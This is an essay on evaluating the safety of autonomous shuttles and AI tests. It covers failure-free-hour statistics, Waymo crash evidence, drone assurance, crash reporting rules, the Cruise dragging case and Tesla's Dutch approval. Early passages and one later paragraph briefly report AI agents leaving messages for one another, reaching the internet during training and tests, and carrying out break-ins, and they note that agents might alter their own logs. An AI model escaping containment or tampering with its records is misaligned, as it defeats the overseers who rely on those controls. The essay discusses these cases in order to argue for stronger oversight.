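AISI is building finer controls on network traffic, along with real-time monitors for evaluations. It will also require staff to justify internet access for each test.

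Redwood Research and METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the behaviour of OpenAI's agents and published their own report. METR's agreement with Anthropic covers an initial eight weeks and gives it access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information. AISI also plans a review by METR. These investigations could correct a company's own account, but they began after the harm. Reviewing three of the main cases is also a lot for one organisation.

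### Should someone outside approve these tests?

In an August 2026 letter to Meta, the Office of US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure obligations for evaluations of the most capable models, and argued that these rules should not wait for a more serious incident. Outside approval would go further, because someone other than the operator would have to agree before a high-risk test could start.

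The main argument for outside review is that the operators imposed risks on people who knew nothing about the tests, and then missed problems that an outsider could have found easily. A reviewer could have asked someone to try opening an ordinary website from inside Irregular's environments, and could have asked which monitors were running in OpenAI's. The restart on 8 July would have been an even better time for an outsider to intervene. OpenAI's staff had dealt with the outage, but someone with no interest in resuming quickly might have asked why agents that were supposed to work alone had overloaded a shared server.

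An outside reviewer asked to approve OpenAI's test would probably have missed the flaws that its agents used, because nobody knew about them. Outsiders also do not necessarily have better judgement. AISI is a public body with specialist staff and no model to sell, and it still left internet access on for agents that its risk assessment no longer covered. An approving authority would probably have to recruit from the same small group of experts.

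The main argument against requiring approval is that it could make AI less safe by delaying the tests that reveal danger. If permission took three months, a developer might release a model with less testing, or run an easier test that didn't need permission. Reviewers could not examine 141,006 runs individually, and they might demand so much isolation that the results no longer showed what a real attacker could do with the model.

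An authority could approve a test environment once and then allow thousands of runs in it, much as the British military gives standing clearances for small drones. The operator would need new approval to open a network connection, remove a monitor or introduce a much more capable model. Accidents also delay testing. Anthropic's external evaluations were on hold for up to five and a half weeks, so a one-week review that caught the open network connection would have saved time.

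Delay is a stronger objection to reviewing urgent tests, such as those run when a developer suspects that a model already in public use has a dangerous ability. An authority could let those tests start immediately in an environment that an independent engineer had recently confirmed was sealed. It could keep the slower review for tests that combine a capable model, reduced safeguards and a route to outside systems. AISI's test would have needed that review. Anthropic's would have counted as sealed on its description alone, so this approach works only if somebody checks the connection.

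The rule would also have to cover training. OpenAI's agents first left messages for one another and reached the internet during training, weeks before the tests that led to the Hugging Face incident. If only evaluations needed approval, nobody outside OpenAI would have reviewed those training runs, and developers would have a reason to classify risky work as training. Britain's military test-flying rules avoid this problem because they apply regardless of what an organisation calls its activity.

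## What failure-free testing can show

A test record may contain no failures only because it is too short to include a rare one. Similarly, a small sample of Anthropic's test transcripts would probably have contained none of the break-ins.

Suppose the shuttle has now driven for 1,000 hours with a safety driver, and the operator reports no failures. A failure here means any controller error that caused harm or would have done so if no one had intervened. The authority wants to know how high the failure rate could still be.

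### The 3/n bound

If failures happen independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). A bus that fails on average once per 1,000 hours has a 37 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 hours without a failure. At two failures per 1,000 hours the chance is 14 per cent, and at three it is 5 per cent. By convention, statisticians rule out rates that would produce a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest rate that remains is the solution of

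e^(−λn) = 0.05, which gives λ = −ln(0.05)/n = 2.996/n, or about 3/n.

If a bus runs for 1,000 hours without a failure, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its failure rate is 3 per 1,000 hours. A bus with a higher rate would pass this test less than 5 per cent of the time. This does not mean that there is a 95 per cent chance that the true rate is below 3 per 1,000 hours.

The operator needs ten times as many hours to support a rate ten times lower. The shuttle's first risk budget was 5 injuries per million hours. Supporting that figure by driving alone would take 600,000 hours without an injury, or 68 years for one bus running day and night.

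A single failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the operator would need roughly 580 more hours without a failure to get back to 3 per 1,000. It might instead start again from zero and report only the successful attempt. A bus that fails 3 times per 1,000 hours on average has a 5 per cent chance of completing any one 1,000-hour test without a failure, but a 40 per cent chance of doing so at least once in ten attempts. The authority should therefore agree on the length of the test beforehand and ask for the results of every attempt.

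### Road deaths and the 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to road deaths in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The US had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, and 3 divided by that rate is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, and they would have to do so without causing a death. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a rate of about 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles for 2022, which reduces the required distance to about 224 million miles.

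Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to estimate its death rate, rather than only show that the rate is below some limit. If the fleet were as dangerous as human drivers, estimating the rate to within 20 per cent would take about 8.8 billion miles, during which about 96 people would die. Injuries are much more common than deaths, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would support the claim that the fleet's injury rate is no worse than that of human drivers.

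When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. That is close to the 275 million failure-free miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but Waymo does not claim that its miles were free of deaths. It counts deaths together with serious injuries and says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths alone. At the 2013 national rate, we would expect about three deaths over that distance. Even one death would put the 95 per cent upper bound at about 1.7 deaths per 100 million miles, which is above the human rate.

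The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger. Waymo's figures imply about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, whereas human drivers on comparable streets would have had about 58. Chance could not plausibly explain a gap that large.

Independent researchers have also found a large reduction in crashes. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* presents a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund. Over about 50 million miles, the researchers counted 64 driverless crashes serious enough for someone to report to the police. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The reduction was 76 per cent in Phoenix but only 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4 per cent higher than the human rate, but Collision Repair Mag notes that this figure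 is based on only about 555,000 Waymo miles. At the average human rate we would expect about two crashes in that distance, so one crash more or less would change the result greatly.

Insurance claims provide a check that does not rely on crash reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than for human drivers.

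These studies have several limits:

- They mostly cover surface streets in a few cities. Waymo excludes freeways from its comparison and says that its cities have no appreciable snowfall.
- The IIHS researchers could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company published enough mileage data.
- Waymo's totals combine many software releases, so they describe the average of everything it has run and do not establish the rate of the latest version.
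- Many of the cars were empty. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 52 per cent of driverless crashes between 2021 and 2024 happened with nobody in the automated vehicle. This accounted for about 42 per cent of the apparent gap between automated and human-driven vehicles in how often a crash injures someone.
- Operators write the crash descriptions. Contact data showed that the automated vehicle was the one that struck in 26 crashes, but a language model that Jang used to read the descriptions recognised only 7 of them.

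In reply to the point about empty cars, Waymo says that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, including pedestrians. It adds that crashes in which an airbag opened fell by about as much as injury crashes, and airbags open whether or not anyone is inside. So I would not expect empty cars to explain most of the difference, and the claim that Waymo's cars have had fewer injury crashes than human drivers where they operate seems well supported. But the authority can learn almost nothing from it about a shuttle with a different controller.

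### Combining clean hours with earlier evidence

The 3/n bound depends only on the number of failure-free hours, so an operator that has also spent months searching a good simulator for failures gets the same bound as one that has done no other work. Engineers faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when civil aviation required failure rates too low to demonstrate in any affordable amount of test flying. As *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) recounts, they concluded that strong confidence has to come partly from other evidence.

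Bayesian inference starts with a prior, which gives a probability to every possible failure rate before the test, and then moves probability away from rates that the test results make unlikely. But nobody can sensibly give the probability that an untried controller fails between two and three times per 10,000 hours. With few or no failures in the data, the updated probabilities also depend heavily on such guesses.

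*Conservative Bayesian inference* requires much less from the assessor. In the version in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), the assessor states a goal ε for the failure rate and a confidence θ that the system already meets it. They also give a lowest possible failure rate, because tyres and other parts can fail even if the controller is perfect.

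Infinitely many priors fit those statements. The method uses whichever one gives the least confidence in the claim under review, which is that the failure rate is at most p. After a clean test, that prior has only two points. It puts probability θ exactly at ε, the worst rate that still meets the goal, and the remaining 1 − θ just above p. A rate just above p makes the claim false and is also the hardest such rate for a clean test to rule out, because a much worse system would probably have failed already. After n clean hours, confidence in the claim is at least

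θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)).

Every other prior that fits the assessor's statements gives at least as much confidence, so the assessor has to defend only those statements, not a full prior distribution.

Suppose the goal for the shuttle is one failure per 10,000 hours, and the simulator work makes the authority 80 per cent confident that the bus meets it. The claim is again that the bus fails at most 3 times per 1,000 hours. Among 100 buses with the same evidence, the worst case is that 80 fail once per 10,000 hours and 20 fail slightly more than 3 times per 1,000 hours. About 72 of the 80 good buses would complete 1,000 hours without a failure, but only about 1 of the 20 bad ones would. A bus that completes 1,000 hours without a failure therefore has a probability of 72/73, or about 98.6 per cent, of being one of the good ones.

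The number of clean hours needed for 95 per cent confidence depends on where the authority starts:

| Confidence before the test that the bus meets its goal | Clean hours needed |
|---|---|
| 80 per cent | About 540 |
| 50 per cent | About 1,020 |
| 10 per cent | About 1,770 |

Zhao and colleagues did the same calculation for Kalra and Paddock's death rate, with the goal of being 100 times safer than human drivers. With 90 per cent prior confidence, a fleet would need 69 million miles without a death. With 10 per cent, it would need 476 million, more than Kalra and Paddock's 275 million.

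Much of the argument between an operator and an authority will therefore be about θ. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simulation, the record of similar systems and the verification of simple safety subsystems, such as one that brings the vehicle to a stop. A good emergency brake can justify confidence that the bus as a whole rarely hurts anyone, but not that the controller rarely makes mistakes. For a learned controller with no close predecessors, I think an authority should be reluctant to start with much more than 50 per cent confidence in the controller, and at that level the method saves hardly any driving.

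No amount of failure-free driving can support a claim that the failure rate is better than the goal, because the assessor never expressed any confidence in such a rate. A failure during the test also sharply reduces confidence. Suppose the lowest possible rate is one failure per million hours, and the bus fails once in its 1,000 hours. The most pessimistic prior now assumes that a bus that meets the goal has this lowest rate, which would make a failure during the test very unlikely. Confidence in the claim therefore drops from 98.6 per cent to about 3 per cent. The authority can avoid so large a drop only by stating and defending further beliefs about the bus.

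A vehicle also needs more failure-free testing when it moves to a new place. Suppose it has driven 69 million miles without a death in one city and then moves to another. If assessors are 99 per cent sure that it will be no more dangerous there, Zhao and colleagues calculate that it needs another 19 million miles without a death to support the same claim. If the assessors are only 80 per cent sure, it needs about 170 million. The same calculation applies to a new software version.

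### Test hours for drones

Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) accepts failure-free hours as formal evidence of reliability. Under its *GM1 Article 11 Annex E*, a drone's designer can provide this evidence through functional tests, which are flights that represent the intended operation. An operator can use the results to meet some of SORA's safety objectives.

| Assurance level | Test hours without a failure | Failure rate supported by 3/n |
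|---|---|---|
| I | 30 | 1 per 10 hours |
| II | 300 | 1 per 100 hours |
| III | 3,000 | 1 per 1,000 hours |
| IV | 30,000 | 1 per 10,000 hours |

The last column gives the 3/n bound, and its figure for level IV matches the rate that EASA associates with that level. Ten drones flying eight hours a day would take just over a year to complete 30,000 hours. The CAA does not consider the method feasible above level V.

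The hours count only if the tests cover the whole envelope in which the operator intends to fly, including its limits and corners. Crews also have to follow the procedures and training they will use later, and the designer has to test an acceptable number of drones. Separate tests trigger failures on purpose where ordinary flying isn't enough, for example to check a parachute. After any loss of control, the designer has to find the cause. If the designer then changes the drone, some or all of the earlier hours may no longer count.

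A drone operator can also earn a higher level through ordinary flying. For example, an operator at level II might start over areas with up to 500 people per square kilometre. After 3,000 hours without a loss of control, the CAA may let it fly at level III over areas with up to 5,000, if nothing else changes and the denser areas introduce no new hazards. That last condition is harder to meet if a learned controller uses a camera, because having ten times as many people on the ground changes the camera's images.

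The CAA also warns that hours of operation do not allow an accurate analysis of some systems, such as software, and asks for other methods for these, such as formal checks of the design. I read this as a reason not to substitute 3,000 failure-free hours for an examination of a learned controller. The CAA is right to require tests at the corners of the envelope, but someone has to know where the corners are, and the conditions at the sunny bend, where the shuttle is unsafe, lie in the middle of its supposed envelope.

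### Why the number of hours can mislead

The 3/n bound describes the mixture of conditions in the test. If later use has a different mixture, the bound may be badly wrong.

At 10 km/h, the bus makes 2,500 trips in 1,000 hours. If the sun is low on 1 trip in 1,000, as we assumed earlier, only two or three of those trips are in low sun. Suppose the controller makes a harmful error on half of the low-sun trips and on no others. It then averages 1.25 failures per 1,000 hours and has a 29 per cent chance of completing the 1,000 hours without one. The bound of 3 failures per 1,000 hours is correct. But if the town adopts a winter timetable with low sun on 1 trip in 20, the rate rises to more than 60 per 1,000 hours, about 20 times the bound.

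The authority should therefore ask for a separate count for each condition that might matter. To support a failure rate of at most 1 in 100 on low-sun trips, the operator needs about 300 such trips without a failure. At the rate they occur naturally, that would take 120,000 hours of driving. If the operator closes the bend to the public and drives past a dummy four times every sunny evening, it would take 75 evenings. Like importance sampling, staged tests of this kind work only if someone has already identified low sun as a condition to test.

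Some rare conditions appear only after a service has grown. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) links to a report that Waymo suspended its service in Atlanta because its cars could not handle floods. By then, Waymo's cars had driven far more than the vehicles in any shuttle trial will.

#### A route is not a random sample

An operator chooses its route, its timetable and which days to cancel. If staff keep the bus in the depot whenever the forecast looks doubtful, the record will include very little driving in doubtful weather. Even Waymo's mileage mostly reflects where its customers want to go.

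Repeated trips on one route also give limited evidence about the rest of the town. If the route has 12 crossings, 2,500 trips test the same 12 crossings 2,500 times, which is useful for a permit on that route. However, some crossings in the town may have a layout that always makes the controller fail. Even if the 12 were a random sample of the town's crossings, a clean record would only show, at 95 per cent confidence, that no more than 22 per cent of the town's crossings have such a layout. Another 10,000 hours on the same route would not lower that figure.

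#### Interventions can hide failures

An operator that counts only collisions will have a very good record if its safety drivers are alert. Under the assumptions in the shuttle's first risk budget, the controller would make about 100 harmful errors in 1,000 hours, but there would be a 99.5 per cent chance that nobody got hurt. An authority that saw only the injury count might conclude that the bus no longer needs a safety driver, even though the driver had prevented the injuries.

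Kalra and Paddock note that developers almost always test with trained operators ready to take over, and can work out afterwards what the vehicle would have done if the operator had not intervened. The number of failures then depends partly on those reconstructions. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, explain that intervening can change the events that would have shown whether the intervention was necessary. If the driver brakes and the pedestrian walks on safely, the controller may have been about to brake as well. A simulation can estimate what would have happened, but the estimate depends on how it models the controller and the pedestrian.

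### Near misses and disengagements

Collisions are rare, so operators often count more common events instead, such as disengagements and near misses. A *disengagement* occurs when control passes from the automated system to a human driver. A *near miss* occurs when the bus comes too close to someone, for instance within one metre, without touching them.

Both are useful for finding faults. If safety drivers take over at the same junction every week, the team knows where to look without waiting for a collision. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, fitted statistical models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements and concluded that such models could also help developers plan further tests.

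In a follow-up paper, Zhao, Salako and colleagues argue against using the same trend to support safety claims. Disengagements can fall for several reasons. Suppose the shuttle's drivers took over 40 times in the first 1,000 hours and 10 times in the next. The controller may have improved, but the operator may also have told drivers to wait longer before taking over, or the drivers may have come to trust the shuttle and stopped watching it closely. Less attentive drivers would make the shuttle more dangerous while improving its record. The count also leaves out the most important cases, in which the driver should have taken over and didn't.

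The authority can estimate the collision rate from near misses only if it knows how many near misses occur for each collision. If 1 near miss in 100 became a collision, 1,000 hours without a near miss would support an upper limit of 3 collisions per 100,000 hours. Human driving might provide such a ratio, but a learned controller can fail differently. A controller that brakes well for everyone it detects could have no near misses on record before it hits someone it fails to detect.

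A near miss is stronger evidence against a controller than the absence of near misses is for it. A single pass at 30 centimetres can be enough to stop a trial, but a month without close passes shows only that the kinds of error that cause them are uncommon.

The records also need to state what kind of failure occurred. In Salako and Muhammad's example, a monitor made four mistakes in 50,000 decisions. Two were needless interventions and two were missed dangers, but a log might record only "four failures". An assessor would probably make cautious assumptions to allow for the missing detail, but Salako and Muhammad show that the conclusions can still be dangerously optimistic. The shuttle's operator should record needless braking and missed pedestrians separately from the first day.

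### The next trial and general use

If an operator has run a bus for 1,000 hours without a failure, that record supports a request to run the same bus for another 100 hours under the same limits far better than it supports a request to sell 50 buses to other towns.

For the next trial, the authority only needs the chance of failure to be low during those 100 hours. Suppose it was again 80 per cent confident at the start that the bus would meet its goal of one failure per 10,000 hours. Zhao and colleagues warn that the most pessimistic prior for one question may be too optimistic for another, so we have to find the worst case again. In the new worst case, the bad buses have a little over 1 failure per 1,000 hours. Such a bus has a fair chance of surviving the first 1,000 hours and failing soon afterwards. Even so, the chance of a harmful error in the next 100 hours is at most 1.8 per cent,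 and the safety driver and the emergency brake would still be there to catch it.

Before the bus had driven at all, the same calculation would have given a limit of 21 per cent on the chance of an error in its first 100 hours. The first trial therefore has to rely mainly on containment, and later ones can rely partly on the record. The next stage should also be short compared with the record so far. If the operator asked for another 1,000 hours instead of 100, the limit would rise from 1.8 to about 15 per cent.

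Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, develop this idea into a way of introducing new systems in stages. Each stage is small enough to keep the risk acceptable, and completing it without a mishap supports a larger one. They designed the method for cases where nobody can show that a system is safe enough for general use before it is widely used. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) describes the same difficulty with driverless cars.

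The main objection is that each stage may bring new conditions as well as more hours. Running ten more buses on the same route in the same weather extends the first bus's record. But its failure-free hours count for much less in ten other towns, where the buses will encounter crossings, crowds and sunsets that the first bus never did. The operator needs either separate evidence that the new towns are no harder or a new trial under tight limits in each one.

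General use also involves far more driving, perhaps without safety drivers. If 50 buses each run 3,000 hours a year for ten years, they drive 1.5 million hours. If they only just met the goal of one failure per 10,000 hours, they would make 150 harmful errors. At 3 failures per 1,000 hours, a rate the trial could not rule out, they would make 4,500. To approve the fleet, the authority would need evidence for every part of the operational design domain, and a safety case that explains why so few of those errors would hurt anyone.

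Waymo similarly uses its safety framework and safety case to decide, before each release, whether a vehicle is safe enough. It uses crash statistics after release to check its safety process, and says that they do not establish whether a vehicle is safe enough. The shuttle's authority could state in each permit how many hours and which conditions the evidence supports, so that nobody can later present permission for 100 hours in dry daylight as approval for a fleet.

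## Records, incident reports and software changes

So far, the authority has had only the operator's word that the shuttle drove 1,000 hours without a failure. The authority should be able to check that claim, and if the shuttle does fail, someone outside the company should be able to work out why. Both depend on what the shuttle records, who keeps the recordings, and whether the shuttle still runs the software it used during those 1,000 hours.

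### What a trial has to record

Suppose the shuttle passes 30 centimetres from a woman at the sunny bend, and the log contains only the shuttle's speed and position. The log shows that the shuttle braked late, which has at least four possible explanations. The controller may have detected her only at the last moment, or it may have commanded braking in time and the monitor passed the command on late. The controller may also have missed her completely, and either the emergency brake or the safety driver braked the shuttle. In either of these last two cases, the controller is worse than it appears from the log, because it would have hit her without the intervention.

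To tell these cases apart, an investigator needs several records from the same few seconds:

| Record | What it would show at the bend |
|---|---|
| Sensor inputs, as the controller received them | Whether glare hid the woman |
| Action the controller proposed | Whether it was going to brake |
| Action the bus carried out | What the motor and brakes did, and when |
| Monitor decisions, with the margin it calculated | Whether the monitor saw her and intervened |
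| Human interventions, with a camera on the driver | Whether the driver braked, and where they were looking |
| Software versions, including maps and settings | Which controller was driving |
| Conditions, such as sun height, wet road and load | Which other trips were comparable |

A separate dashboard camera is a poor substitute for the first row, because it might show the woman clearly when the controller's own image was white with glare. All the parts also need a common clock. If the monitor's clock is 0.3 seconds behind the brakes' clock, the investigator may get the order of events wrong. At 25 km/h, the bus travels about 2 metres in that time.

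A short trial can keep all its sensor data. If the sensors produce 20 megabytes a second, 500 hours of driving come to 36 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives. Large fleets usually save only the data around certain events, which means something has to recognise each event. A controller that failed to detect a person would not flag that moment for saving.

The legal minimum can be much lower. California DMV's *Adopted Regulatory Text Article 3.8*, which covers commercial deployment, requires the manufacturer to certify that each vehicle stores sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision, and to keep the data for three years. The near miss at the bend would not count, because the bus touched nobody. The clause also sets no minimum for data from after the collision, which can matter just as much.

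Software agents need the same records, with commands and network traffic in place of camera images. Anthropic was able to find its break-ins months later only because it had kept the transcripts. An agent may be able to access its own logs, so the operator should store them on a system the agent cannot change.

### Lodging the plan beforehand

Before the first trip, the operator should give the authority a dated plan that states what it expects to find and how it will judge the result. The criteria for stopping belong in it too. For the step to 11 km/h, the shuttle's plan might contain:

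- **Hypothesis:** in dry daylight, the bus keeps a margin of at least 2.5 metres from every pedestrian.
- **Measure of success:** the smallest margin on each trip, taken from the laser scanner.
- **Size:** 300 trips, at least 60 of them with the sun low.
- **Exclusions:** only trips on days when the scanner failed its morning check.
- **Version:** the exact controller, monitor and map.

Without such a plan, an operator can choose its measure after seeing the results. Suppose a new controller is no better than the old one, and the team compares them on 20 independent measures. If each has a 5 per cent chance of showing an improvement by luck, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one does. The rule on exclusions prevents a similar problem. If an operator may exclude trips afterwards for reasons such as a dirty camera, it can turn three failures in 300 trips into a record with no failures,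 without falsifying any data.

Medicine offers some evidence that this matters. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) looked at large heart-disease trials funded by one American institute. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 per cent) reported a significant benefit. Of 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main measure in advance, only 2 (8 per cent) did. Other things about the trials also changed over those years, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

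If the team learns during the trial that the plan is flawed, it should be free to change it, as long as it dates each change and gives a reason before looking at the results concerned. Unplanned findings can help locate faults, but they shouldn't count as evidence of safety, for the same reason that the British military bars exploratory results from safety cases. An operator worried about competitors could file the plan confidentially with the authority, which would publish it when the trial ends.

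### Who should hold the data

The operator understands the data best but also has the strongest reason to discard some of it. If the authority held all the data, it would have to store and protect months of video of people walking through the town, and it may have nobody who can read the logs.

The operator could keep the full data and send the authority a *hash* of each day's files. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and any change to the file produces a different one. If the operator later edits the recording from the sunny bend, its hash will no longer match the one the authority holds. But the authority can't use hashes to detect a file that the operator never listed, or to make anyone hand a file over. So for every collision, near miss and intervention, the bus should also automatically send a copy of the raw data to someone independent, before the operator has decided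 what happened. The public may also be entitled to some of this data.

FiveAI's London trials relied more on trust. TRL's *StreetWise* (2019), the public summary of the trials' safety case, states that FiveAI captured data on all trips and would give the authorities "all pertinent data recorded" after an incident. It does not explain who would decide what was pertinent. The summary describes FiveAI's procedures for managing risk but contains no test results, so outsiders could not learn from it how the cars had driven.

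### What companies must report

A US federal order, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), requires listed companies to report certain crashes of vehicles with automated driving systems or Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. NHTSA maintains the list, which includes makers of small driverless shuttles such as EasyMile and Navya. The order has applied since 16 June 2025 and runs for three years from April 2025.

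A crash is reportable if the system was on during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. A company must also report a crash in which its vehicle touched nothing but allegedly contributed, for example by braking suddenly. The deadline runs from when the company hears of the crash, even if it hears from a news report it has not verified.

| Duty | What triggers a report | How soon | What the public sees |
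|---|---|---|---|
| Federal order, serious crashes | A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag opening or a vehicle striking a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user; for automated driving systems, also a vehicle towed away | 5 days | Most of the report |
| Federal order, other crashes of automated driving systems | Damage likely to exceed $1,000; below that, crashes with no other vehicle or where the automated vehicle did the striking | The 15th of the next month | Most of the report |
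| California, collisions | Under the earlier testing rule, any damage, injury or death; the 2026 rules widen collision reporting | 10 days under the earlier rule | The department has posted collision reports online |
| California, other events | System failures, stranded vehicles, hard braking and traffic violations | Varies; 72 hours to answer a police notice | Varies |

Until 2025, companies had to report the most serious crashes to NHTSA within one day and update the report after ten. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* defends the change to five days on the grounds that companies had to keep staff available at weekends and on holidays, the agency's own follow-up often began several days later, and most companies called the agency about major crashes anyway. The agency expects the changes as a whole to reduce the annual paperwork from about 31,000 hours to 19,000.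 Accepting later reports in return for less paperwork seems reasonable for finding defects in production cars. It is less suitable for a trial, where five days could mean another 100 trips with the same fault.

NHTSA publishes most fields but lets companies claim confidentiality for three: the version of the automation, whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain, and the written account of what happened. An outsider trying to learn whether a software release had made a controller worse would need all three. Claiming confidentiality doesn't guarantee it, and companies are supposed to limit their claims. NHTSA also notes that companies sometimes classified driver assistance as automated driving and vice versa, so even the published fields may contain errors.

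The federal order does not require reports of near misses. The California DMV's list comes closer because it includes hard braking. The DMV also collects miles travelled, which are needed to calculate a rate. According to Covington, it can also send a manufacturer a notice demanding information about risky behaviour.

California has replaced disengagements with system failures as one of its main measures. California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* mentions comments supporting the change, which removes a count that drivers could lower by waiting longer before taking over. But the engineering standard J3016 defines such a failure as a malfunction that prevents the system from driving reliably. When low sun blinds the shuttle's controller, every part may be working as designed, so the operator would have to decide whether that counts as a malfunction.

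EU rules require more reporting in civil aviation, where pilots and airlines must report specified dangerous events within 72 hours even if nobody was hurt. Authorities keep individual reports confidential to encourage people to report. A trial authority could also keep safety drivers' reports confidential, since drivers may otherwise hesitate to report their own lapses.

### The Cruise collision

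At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a street in San Francisco. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her and stopped with her underneath. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and started a standard response, which was to pull over. The taxi dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7 miles an hour before stopping again. She survived with severe injuries, and the other driver fled.

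The car pulled over as a fallback, which did harm because the software had misjudged the car's state. When Cruise recalled the software of 950 cars that November, it estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might happen once in 10 million to 100 million miles. Its driverless cars had covered only about 5 million miles. No practical amount of test driving would have revealed the fault, so the authorities depended on an honest account of the first case.

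Cruise staff already knew about the dragging when they met officials from several agencies the next day. California's motor vehicle department later said that the video it saw ended when the taxi first stopped, that nobody mentioned the second movement, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. The department received the full video on 13 October. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video at the meeting.

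The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had tried to play the full video in the meetings, but that poor internet connections had probably kept officials in some of them from seeing the dragging clearly. Staff knew about the dragging but did not mention it, relying on the video to show it. The lawyers blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that the company had set out to deceive officials in those meetings. That last finding deserves some caution because Cruise was paying for the investigation.

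The written record is clearer. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA under the federal order left out the dragging. The consequences came over the following year:

- On 24 October 2023, California suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. The state said that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test with safety drivers, but it soon stopped driverless operation everywhere.
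- In June 2024, California's Public Utilities Commission approved a penalty of $112,500 for withholding information.
- In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over the incomplete reports and to accept extra reporting duties.
- In November 2024, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to a criminal fine of $500,000. Prosecutors deferred the case on conditions.

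The penalties total about $2.1 million, which is small for a company in which General Motors had invested billions. The suspension harmed the company far more, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

Faster deadlines would not have helped, since Cruise filed its first report within a day. The state's only account of the crash came from Cruise, which had an interest in how the crash was described. Officials could not ask about the car's second movement because they didn't know it had happened, and California's new power to demand information would have the same limitation. They learned of the movement because another agency had seen more than they had.

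Nobody can now be certain what each official saw on the screen, which is a good reason not to accept a video played at a meeting as evidence. The dispute could not have arisen if the taxi had automatically sent an independent holder its raw data up to the time someone physically secured the car. The shuttle's permit could require this, and could make any material omission from a report a reason to suspend the trial, even if the omitted event turned out to be harmless.

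### Tesla's approval in the Netherlands

Another dispute about evidence that outsiders cannot see concerns Tesla's driver assistance in Europe. The system is approved for use, rather than permitted for a trial, so owners can switch it on during everyday driving with no test plan or end date. The driver remains legally responsible.

The Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, granted the first European approval of Tesla Assisted Driving on 10 April 2026. TechCentral.ie's *Tesla's Christmas wish* reports that this followed 18 months of testing. The system steers, accelerates and brakes, while a cabin camera checks that the driver is watching the road. Tesla changed its name in Europe from Full Self-Driving (Supervised) after objections from Germany's transport ministry.

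In August 2026, Reuters reported on the secrecy of the test evidence behind the approval. Approval authorities commonly treat a manufacturer's file as a commercial secret, with some justification, since competitors could learn from it and companies might volunteer less if everything they submitted became public. The RDW has defended the system itself by saying that it only assists a driver, and in June it said that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres on Dutch roads "without any relevant incidents".

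That figure is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The public does not know which incidents count as relevant. Dutch roads see roughly five deaths per billion vehicle-kilometres, so we would expect about 0.1 deaths in 24 million kilometres of ordinary driving, and a record without deaths is almost no evidence about the risk of fatal crashes. The figure also covers the system and an attentive driver together, so to judge the system alone, an outsider would need to know how often drivers had to take over.

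The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, warned in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) that an unelected committee, meeting behind closed doors, could allow hands-off driving in cities and on rural roads across the EU based on one country's approval. National governments send experts to the committee, so it has some accountability, but those experts cannot correct the RDW's mistakes if they see only its conclusions.

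Governments have raised more specific concerns. Sweden's Transport Administration wanted Tesla to remove a setting that lets the driver make the car exceed the speed limit, according to TechCentral.ie, and France raised similar concerns about speeding and attention. After talks with Germany, Tesla reduced the maximum from 50 to 10 per cent over the limit. Without access to the test results, it is much harder to object to a fault that appears in one kind of low sun, because a driver can't find it as easily as a speed setting.

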